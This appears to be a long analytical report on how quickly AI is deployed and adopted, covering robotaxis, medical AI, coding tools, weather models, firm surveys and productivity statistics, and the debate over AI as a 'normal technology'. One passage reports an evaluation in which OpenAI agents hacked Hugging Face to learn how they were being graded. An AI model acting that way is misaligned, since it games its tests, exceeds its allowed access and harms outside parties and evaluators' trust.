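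Regulators can also restrict or withdraw approval. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 one Californian regulator let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Three months later another Californian regulator banned Waymo from freeways. A single accident was enough for Cruise, the taxi company that General Motors owned, to lose approval. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise wasn't fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

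### Medicine

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, demand for radiologists is higher than it was then. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015.

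Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. This distinction is a large part of the explanation, because radiologists also choose which scans to do, talk to patients and advise other doctors. According to Mousa, they spend a minority of their time reading images. Most of the AI tools look for only one or a few conditions each, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover what one radiologist does.

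In a more worrying case, hospitals adopted a program before outsiders had tested it. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that hundreds of hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

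Researchers in Michigan measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alarms were for patients who had sepsis.

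A later study by Kamran and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, suggests why the model's reported performance had been better. The same measure was 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was largely picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so its high score came from patients who no longer needed a warning.

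Google's eye-screening software was sound, but the clinics that used it weren't like the laboratory. The system looked for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Beede and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand and reported what they found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had no dark room to take them in. Slow internet connections kept patients waiting. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, because a referral could mean a long trip to a hospital.

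After this experience, a larger Thai study went well, though the clinics and procedures had needed at least as much work as the algorithm. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed more than 7,600 patients and found that the system caught 91% of cases that needed referral, while specialists reading the same images caught 85%.

The strongest recent evidence in medicine is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

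| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers caught by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Number of readings | 44% fewer | – |

The second row matters most, because finding more cancers is no benefit if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The fall from 1.76 to 1.55 could be due to chance, so the trial shows that AI screening is no worse on this measure but does not yet show that it is better. The trial does clearly show that AI screening saves radiologists time.

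The MASAI researchers began recruiting in April 2021 and had to follow every woman for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed, so they did not publish the final results until January 2026. By then the software was five years old. A hospital that insists on trial evidence will usually buy either an old version or a new one that nobody has tested in the same way.

Trials can go faster when the outcome shows up sooner. In 2025 Korom and colleagues reported on an AI assistant that checked clinicians' decisions during 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who reviewed the records. At first, clinicians often ignored the assistant's most serious warnings. They began to act on more of these warnings only after the clinics appointed colleagues to coach them and started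 tracking how they responded. The study found no clear difference in whether patients felt better afterwards.

### Software and office work

One of the most careful early studies of AI in programming found that it slowed programmers down, even though programming should be an easy case. Programmers are comfortable with computers, new tools arrive over the internet, and a computer can check much of the output.

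Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. The developers worked on 246 real tasks in mature projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

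Other experiments found large gains. In one by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a small web server from scratch in 56% less time with an AI assistant. This is compatible with the METR result, because a new, self-contained program has no hidden conventions, while the METR developers knew their own projects far better than the AI did. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) attributes their slowdown partly to the time they spent reviewing and correcting suggestions.

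The 19% figure is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. METR began a second experiment in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first study now seemed to be 18% faster with AI, while new recruits seemed to be 4% faster. Neither result was clearly different from zero. Both estimates are probably too low, because many developers had begun to withhold tasks from the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. Their dependence on AI was making the experiment unreliable, but it is also a sign of adoption.

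METR also studied whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, an AI system tries to fix a reported fault in a real software project, and the project's tests check its solution. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review such solutions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject good human work. The AI systems, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their solutions in response to comments, whereas a human contributor would. The result is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about what the systems could do with feedback.

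At companies, the bottleneck seems to have moved from writing code to checking it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data from the software firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than output. The data aren't experimental, so other changes at the firms may be partly responsible, but they fit the pattern in factories that installed electric motors without changing their layout. Some firms have reorganised further. At the payments company Stripe, AI agents complete over 1,300 changes a week that contain no human-written code.

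For office work more generally, the most realistic test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents 240 freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

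A success rate of 41% would be hopeless for a car, but it can already be worth paying for in freelance work. Suppose a client would pay a professional $600, needs $60 worth of time to check an AI's attempt, and hires the professional if the attempt fails. If the AI itself costs almost nothing, the expected saving is

success rate × $600 − $60

A client who tries the AI first loses $45 per project at a 2.5% success rate and gains $188 at 41.3%. The break-even point is 10%, which the best agents passed during those 13 months. This is the threshold model of adoption again, with reliability in place of acreage. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work, which is doubtful for work such as structural drawings or legal documents.

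The index still leaves out much of an office job. Each project comes with a complete brief and all the files, and nobody changes their mind halfway through. A high score is strong evidence that a system can complete self-contained projects, but weaker evidence that it can do a job where half the effort goes into finding out what people want.

### Weather

For decades, weather services have made forecasts by simulating the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. In 2022 several groups published neural networks that learned from past weather instead. The best known were FourCastNet (Nvidia and partners), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and GraphCast (Google DeepMind). GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine, and it beat the leading European physics model on about 90% of the quantities its developers checked.

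In February 2025, three years after the FourCastNet paper, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics model, put its own AI model into regular operation alongside it. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). AFP reports that this model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

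AI weather models came into use quickly mainly because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. A weather service can run a new model alongside the old one and compare both with what happened, day after day, without putting anyone at risk. Researchers can also test a model on past years that they kept out of its training. They had already agreed on how to score forecasts, so a good result in a paper meant much the same to the model's future users as it did to researchers.

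The data and the users were already there too. European researchers had spent years combining old observations into a consistent record of the global atmosphere since 1940, and anyone could download it. Forecasters already compared several models before issuing a forecast, so they could add an AI model to the comparison and ignore it if it produced something absurd. They needed no new equipment, and the public didn't have to do anything.

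The three years make AI's deployment look somewhat faster than it was, because they leave out the decades that weather services spent building satellites, archives and methods of verification. The AI models replaced only one component of a working system, as diesel locomotives did, and they still start from an estimate of current conditions that the traditional systems produce.

Weather also has rare events, and evidence of how well a model forecasts them builds up more slowly. A year provides thousands of ordinary temperature forecasts but only about a dozen Atlantic storms, few of which intensify suddenly. Forecasters have good reason to keep the physics models running, because a network trained on past weather may do badly on a storm unlike any before it.

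### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

| | When errors show | Who can catch them first | What users must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather models | Within days, every day | A forecaster with other models | Almost nothing |
| Programming tools | Minutes to months | A reviewer | How they review and test |
| Breast screening | Up to two years | A radiologist | How they share out the scans |
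| Driverless taxis | At once, but the worst are very rare | Often nobody | Little for riders, much for cities and operators |

The most important difference seems to be how expensive or harmful it is to find out that a system is wrong. Weather services could learn about errors in private, with little expense or harm, while Waymo often learns about them on public roads. People can also use an unreliable system early if a competent person checks its output before it can do harm, as programmers do, although the checking takes up part of the time that the AI saves.

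How much users have to change explains less of the lag on its own. Passengers adapted easily to driverless taxis, but the taxis were still slow to arrive. Four fields are also too few to separate these influences, particularly since weather models have an advantage in every column of the table.

In several of these cases the test was flawed. Epic's test credited the sepsis model for recognising patients doctors were already treating. SWE-bench accepted code that maintainers would have rejected. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians, and the early tests of the eye-screening system used better photographs than a busy clinic could take. Hinton mistook a test of reading scans for a test of a radiologist's whole job.

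A flawed test makes deployment lag look longer than it is, because it dates the working prototype too early. Hospitals didn't have a working sepsis detector, so the delay in benefiting from one wasn't due to slow adoption. A forecaster should first ask whether the test used the same inputs, the same moment of decision and the same standard of acceptance as the job. If it didn't, part of the delay after the test is time needed for further invention, which better management or lighter regulation won't remove.

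## How far AI use has spread and what it has changed

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about 20% to nearly 90%, largely because researchers count different firms and define use differently. The evidence on how heavily firms use AI is more consistent. Most adopters use it for a small part of their work, and few firms have noticed any effect on output or employment.

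### How many firms use AI?

Official surveys give the lowest figures. The U.S. Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, surveyed 3,503 businesses by phone between January and April 2026. It found that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, as Ingham reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Britain's statistics office, the ONS, put the share in June 2026 at 35% for firms with at least ten employees and 28% for smaller ones.

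Other methods give much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives and found that 69% of firms used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), by the investor Nathan Benaich, compares payment records from Ramp, which handles business spending, with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

| Source | When | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
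| U.S. Census Bureau | To 3 May 2026 | US firms of all sizes | Use in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | January–April 2026 | 3,503 UK firms | Current use | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | UK firms with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | US firms in Ramp's payment data | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
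| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Any AI technology | 69% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Part of the gap comes from firm size. A count of firms gives a two-person shop as much weight as a large bank. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

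Executives in the United States put the figure at 78% that same winter. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve treats this as the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI. If so, weighting by employment explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two American figures. The rest presumably comes from differences in who answers and how much use they think is worth mentioning. Executives may also want to seem up to date.

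Payment records avoid that last problem, but they miss free tools and include unused subscriptions. Ramp's customers also aren't a random sample of firms. McKinsey's sample is skewed towards big companies, and 36% of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Adoption was around 9% in mid-2025, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), and 18% that winter under the broader question. We can't tell from these figures how much of the doubling was real growth.

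The British doubling is more convincing, because the government repeated an earlier survey and the ONS also recorded a steep rise, from 12% in late 2023. Firms hadn't planned this increase. Technopolis Group, which helped run the 2025 survey, reported that only 5% of businesses intended to adopt AI soon and 80% had no plans to. Even if every firm with a plan had adopted it, the share using AI would have reached only 21%. American firms have recently predicted their own AI use more accurately. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did, according to TechInformed.

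Many employees also use AI without their firm reporting it. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used it for work or education. Surveys of workers and surveys of firms can even rank regions in opposite orders. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that American workers use AI more than European ones, but firm surveys put Europe ahead.

### How much people use it

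The best data on how intensively people use AI come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which asks American adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code). The first row below comes from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and the others come from *Does generative AI save time at work?* on The FRED Blog.

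| | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours between 2024 and 2026 came from new users. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, and they probably are, but only slightly. If users work average hours, dividing assisted hours by the share of weekly users gives about 5.8 hours per user in a 40-hour week in 2024 and 6.4 hours in 2026. Hours per user rose by about 11%, while the number of users rose by 39%.

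Some people use AI at work while others in the same occupation don't. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten main tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did regularly and which ones AI helped with. They call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half, according to Equitable Growth's summary, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

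The impression is similar in Britain, where only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees told the ONS that they use it extensively. The average adopter used 1.6 kinds of AI technology in June 2026, up from 1.4 in late 2023. Counting technologies is a poor way to measure how much a firm uses AI, because a firm could run half its business on one language model and still count as using one technology. The question about extensive use is new, and large firms often didn't know the answer.

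### Faster than the personal computer?

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer (PC) and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. They started with IBM's 1981 machine for the PC and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. Two years after ChatGPT's release, overall adoption of generative AI was nearly double that of PCs three years after IBM's launch, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*. Generative AI was also ahead of the internet at a similar stage.

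AI's lead over PCs was much smaller at work, where 28% of people used AI after two years and 25% used PCs after three. Bick, Blandin and Deming described AI's adoption at work as equally fast in an earlier draft, but as faster in the published version.

Generative AI's lead over the personal computer is larger in more recent figures. The economist Alan Krueger found that about 37% of American workers used a computer at work in 1989, eight years after IBM launched its PC. Generative AI passed that level in about three and a half years, even though the AI survey counts only people who used it in the past week.

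But trying AI costs very little. IBM's basic PC cost $1,565 in 1981, more than a month's pay for a typical worker, while anyone with a phone or laptop could use ChatGPT for free. According to Magazine Manager's *AI Everywhere*, Bick and his colleagues thought portability and cost probably explained AI's faster spread. The internet is a closer comparison, but early users still had to buy a computer and pay for a connection.

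Under the threshold model of adoption, buying a PC was evidence that an employer expected a sizeable benefit, whereas someone may adopt a free tool for help with only one email a week.

Hours of use are a fairer measure, and they make AI's progress look less dramatic, since it helps with about one work hour in sixteen. A secretary or accountant with a PC in 1984 may well have spent half the day on it, though there doesn't seem to be a comparable national figure for PC hours. Hours of use will become less informative as AI agents improve. If an agent works alone all afternoon after two minutes of instructions, its user may report only two more minutes of use.

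### When access doesn't bring use

Students who are given an AI tool do not necessarily use it. In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low reported on a randomised trial of Khan Academy, an online learning service, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Some students had a version with an AI tutor but seldom used the tutor. The programme produced small gains, which were similar with and without the tutor.

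The trial is good evidence about what happens when schools make a tutor available, but weak evidence about what the tutor can do for a student who uses it. The average effect of offering a tool is roughly

share who use it × effect on those who do

If 10% of students used a tutor and it raised their scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average across all students would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, which would be nearly impossible to detect in 18 schools. The same arithmetic applies when a company buys AI subscriptions for everyone and looks for a change in its total output, if few employees use them.

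### What executives have seen and what they expect

Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using the same questions in each country. Most respondents were chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers. Their firms used AI most often to generate text, then to create images and process data. Adoption was higher at larger, younger, more productive and better-paying firms.

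More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but usage averaged only 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Most had seen no effect on their firms:

| | Past three years | Expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 89% report no effect | +1.4% |
| Employment | More than 90% report no effect | −0.7% |
| Output | – | +0.8% |

The three expected changes are consistent, because producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people raises output per person by about 1.5%. Roughly half of the expected gain comes from extra output and half from fewer staff. Little of it can come from new adopters, because the executives expect the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%.

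American executives expected a larger productivity gain, 2.25%. The researchers also asked American employees, who expected AI to *increase* employment at their firms by 0.5%.

The survey's finding of no effect makes large average effects by the end of 2025 very unlikely, but small ones could have gone unnoticed. The three-year period began around the time ChatGPT launched, so most firms can't have used generative AI for all of it. The researchers measured productivity as sales per employee, which can move by several per cent in a year because of demand or prices, so an executive would have trouble noticing a change of half a per cent from AI.

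It also predates much of the recent progress. When the interviews began, the best AI agents were still failing nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Executives who based their forecasts on the AI of 2025 may have expected too little. But their firms had shown almost no gain so far, so even a forecast of 1.4% was somewhat optimistic.

The ONS found little change in staffing as late as June 2026. Among British firms that used AI to improve their operations, 6% had cut their headcount because of it, 1% had increased it and 63% reported no change. Most of the others were unsure or thought the question didn't apply.

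### Is AI in the productivity statistics?

Output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That is well above the 1.3% average from 1972 to 1988, the slow period that prompted Solow's remark about computers. But it is at the low end of the range for the past two years, a period when AI use rose throughout.

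Some commentators think AI's effect on productivity is already visible. Tsipursky (2026), in *AI’s Productivity Is Finally Hitting the Real Economy*, notes that American output has grown while the number of workers has barely changed, and attributes much of this to chatbots. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but companies have an obvious reason to say their AI spending is paying off.

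Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they think AI's effect on national productivity is still small. Their reason is that productivity growth picked up before generative AI had spread. This timing is strong evidence that something else started the pickup, but weaker evidence about what has sustained it, because the original causes could have faded while AI's contribution grew.

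The survey of workers suggests roughly how large that contribution could be. Reported time savings rose by 0.6 percentage points in a little under two years. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, AI would have added about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth, or roughly a seventh of the latest figure. Nobody could reliably detect an effect that small in national productivity growth, which often changes by more for unrelated reasons.

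The true contribution could be smaller, because workers may spend some of the saved time on breaks and may overestimate how much they save, as the programmers in METR's first experiment did. It could also be larger, because time savings don't include improvements in quality or projects that nobody would have started without AI.

Carollo and colleagues expect data centre construction to help raise productivity growth over the next several years. Faster growth in output per hour could then partly reflect more equipment per worker, so it wouldn't by itself prove that offices had learned to use AI well.

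AI has had little visible effect so far on the accounts of companies outside the technology industry. Peck reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. The companies with flat results could be in the early part of a J-curve, but these two measures aren't enough to tell.

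The American executives' forecast of a 2.25% productivity gain over three years is a better test. It works out to about 0.75 points a year, more than twice the contribution implied by workers' time savings. If AI raises productivity that much across the economy, the gain should be easy to see by the end of 2028, unless something else slows productivity growth at the same time.

### What holds firms back, and why software is different

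Executives mostly describe an organisational problem. Someone from Peck's outlet attended a private dinner for heads of human resources, where one described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Brian Elliott, who works for a workplace consultancy, told Peck that individuals report gains but their companies see no results. He said AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

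In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Such accounts from consultants and AI suppliers are plausible but not neutral, because consultants earn money from reorganising companies and an AI supplier would rather blame slow sales on its customers' habits than on its product.

British firms reported more ordinary problems to the ONS, most commonly difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and a lack of expertise in its earlier research. In June 2026, 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barriers to adopting AI, more than the 35% that used it. So some firms apparently could adopt AI but don't see enough reason to.

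There is better evidence that management matters. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that good management practices in British firms were more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that set targets well were particularly likely to use AI. A general tendency for better-run firms to adopt new technology sooner wouldn't alone explain why the link is stronger for AI. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption in Europe and the United States was also closely linked to whether employers actively encouraged it.

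Software has changed more than other office work. About two in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations were scaling up the use of AI coding agents, compared with 31% at large companies (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Nearly a third said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with such tools.

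One likely reason is that software teams had made many of the complementary investments long before AI agents arrived. They had automated tests, a record of every change and a habit of reviewing each other's work, so they could check an agent's code much as they checked a colleague's. Few teams that write contracts or plan budgets have anything similar.

Programmers may also have more freedom to choose their tools. In the survey of job tasks, workers in occupations with a lot of autonomy often used AI more than economists' measures of its potential had predicted, while clerical workers used it less. Bick and his co-authors suggest that clerical workers may face stricter privacy and compliance rules and have weaker technical skills.

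Official statistics may understate how much AI has changed software. When a firm cancels a $50,000 subscription and uses AI to build a replacement for $5,000, the supplier loses a sale that statisticians would have counted. The replacement has no market price, so statisticians usually value it at what it cost to make. Measured output can therefore fall even though the firm has a program that does the same job.

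## Whether the historical lag will hold for advanced AI

Past technologies took decades to change the economy, largely because factories, laws and working habits changed slowly. Better AI may not speed those changes up much, but some uses of AI don't depend on them. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, and one person can do damage with a model that hardly anyone else uses. The lag could stay long for most of the economy but be very short for AI research and some kinds of harm.

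### The case for decades

The best-known argument for a long lag comes from the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They mean that AI will change society through the same slow steps as earlier general-purpose technologies. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

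1. AI has effects when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
2. Safety, the need to learn from use, organisations and law all limit how fast people can deploy it.
3. These limits don't loosen much as AI becomes more capable.
4. Transformative effects on the economy and society will therefore take decades.

They offer this as their median outcome and give no probabilities.

Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified that they don't expect AI progress to stall. They think their argument doesn't depend on whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. They also distinguish making a feature available from getting people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than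 1% of users used them on any given day.

GPT-5 then began to choose automatically when to think, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Millions of people didn't have to change their habits, because OpenAI had changed the product. This is less helpful to the case for slow diffusion, since it shows that at least some barriers can fall very quickly.

A larger qualification concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. According to the guide, the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve this. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) again argued that the framework holds "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs.

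The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the most detailed reply to the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and make most calculations about slow diffusion irrelevant. It also argues that the essay is wrong about diffusion even without recursive self-improvement.

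### Effects without a customer

The premise that effects come from deployment is close to true by definition, because a model has no effect until someone runs it. But developers run their models long before customers do. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an evaluation in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. The damage happened during a test and did not depend on customers adopting anything.

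Counting a test as deployment would preserve the premise that AI has effects only once it is deployed. But the premise would then give less support to the conclusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that people needn't worry so much about the speed of development because they can intervene when AI is deployed. If effects can begin in the laboratory, there may be no time between development and deployment.

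### Cautious institutions and bold individuals

Part of the essay's evidence that safety slows deployment is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of them still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that the failures of more complex models are hard to foresee, as with Epic's sepsis model. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce this caution.

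The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most conservative users, and that the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people didn't wait for their employer to choose a system, sign a contract and run training sessions. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives similar reasons for fast adoption: AI runs on existing digital infrastructure, and people can use it by typing or speaking. Electricity, by contrast, took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households.

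Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures don't show what people use AI for. For example, an American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this use included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice liability and professional codes still discourage doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

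The critics are right that individuals can bypass institutions, and surveys of workers and firms support this. But a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still sees about the same number of patients in the same clinic. The first effects appear when bold users adopt a tool, but the effect on a whole economy depends on how much everyone else changes. Bold users can speed up that wider effect if they also take business from their rivals. A software firm with better tools might do that within a year or two, but it would be harder for a hospital, which can't easily double in size.

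The AI Futures Project also argues that AI doesn't need a mass market to reach its most important adopters, which are the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and 51% of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week. A single government decision can affect millions of people who have never used AI, so hours of use may be a poor measure of AI's importance. The group cites a report that officials used a chatbot to work out tariff rates in 2025, though the government denies that they did.

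Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret, so their argument can't rule out fast effects there. But armies have often been slow to buy new equipment in quantity, and developing a technology first may not be enough to gain an advantage. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology through their economies, not the ones that pioneered it.

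### Learning from use

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. Both systems improved through practice, but developers could put the cars into harder traffic only once the cars were safe enough in easier traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever errors have serious consequences and simulations are poor, including in drug testing and economic policy.

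The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It concludes that the slowness comes from today's AI needing far more examples than a person does, and that nobody has shown this must continue.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Learning to drive is also different from proving that one drives safely. RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death is the amount of driving needed for proof, and it stays the same however quickly the car learns. Society accepts much weaker evidence from a teenager partly because one teenager's bad habit affects only one car, while a fault in a robotaxi's software affects thousands of cars at once.

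AI that learns from fewer examples would therefore shorten the time needed to build a good driver, surgeon or chemist. It would do less to shorten the time needed to convince regulators, unless they also came to trust simulations or other indirect evidence.

### Do the limits loosen as AI improves?

Most of the disagreement is about whether better AI would remove the limits on deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system doesn't remove them. Individuals learn new tools slowly but fairly predictably. Changing a law or a large organisation is less predictable, because many people have to agree. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by not modernising it are now obvious.

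They also doubt that AI will usually speed up the bottleneck. Earlier software has already sped up much of the easy work, and the remaining delay may be the wait for a permit, an inspection or a court date. In a lawsuit, both sides can use AI to produce more documents, so both have more to read and neither is much better off.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also sets out the opposite view, that highly capable systems might learn on the job, adapt to an organisation as it is and solve their own deployment problems. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to get the most out of electric motors, but if an AI system can do what a remote employee does, a firm could give it an account and a manager and change little else.

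More capable AI can also speed adoption by making it more profitable. Suppose a firm would have to spend $1 million on reorganising to use AI well. If AI then saves $100,000 a year, the firm recovers its money in ten years, and many managers will wait. If a better system saves $1 million a year, the firm recovers it in one. The reorganisation is just as difficult, but far more firms will find it worth doing. The claim that limits don't loosen with capability is therefore too strong for ordinary businesses. It is more plausible where a law forbids something, or where the people who would have to agree expect to lose from it.

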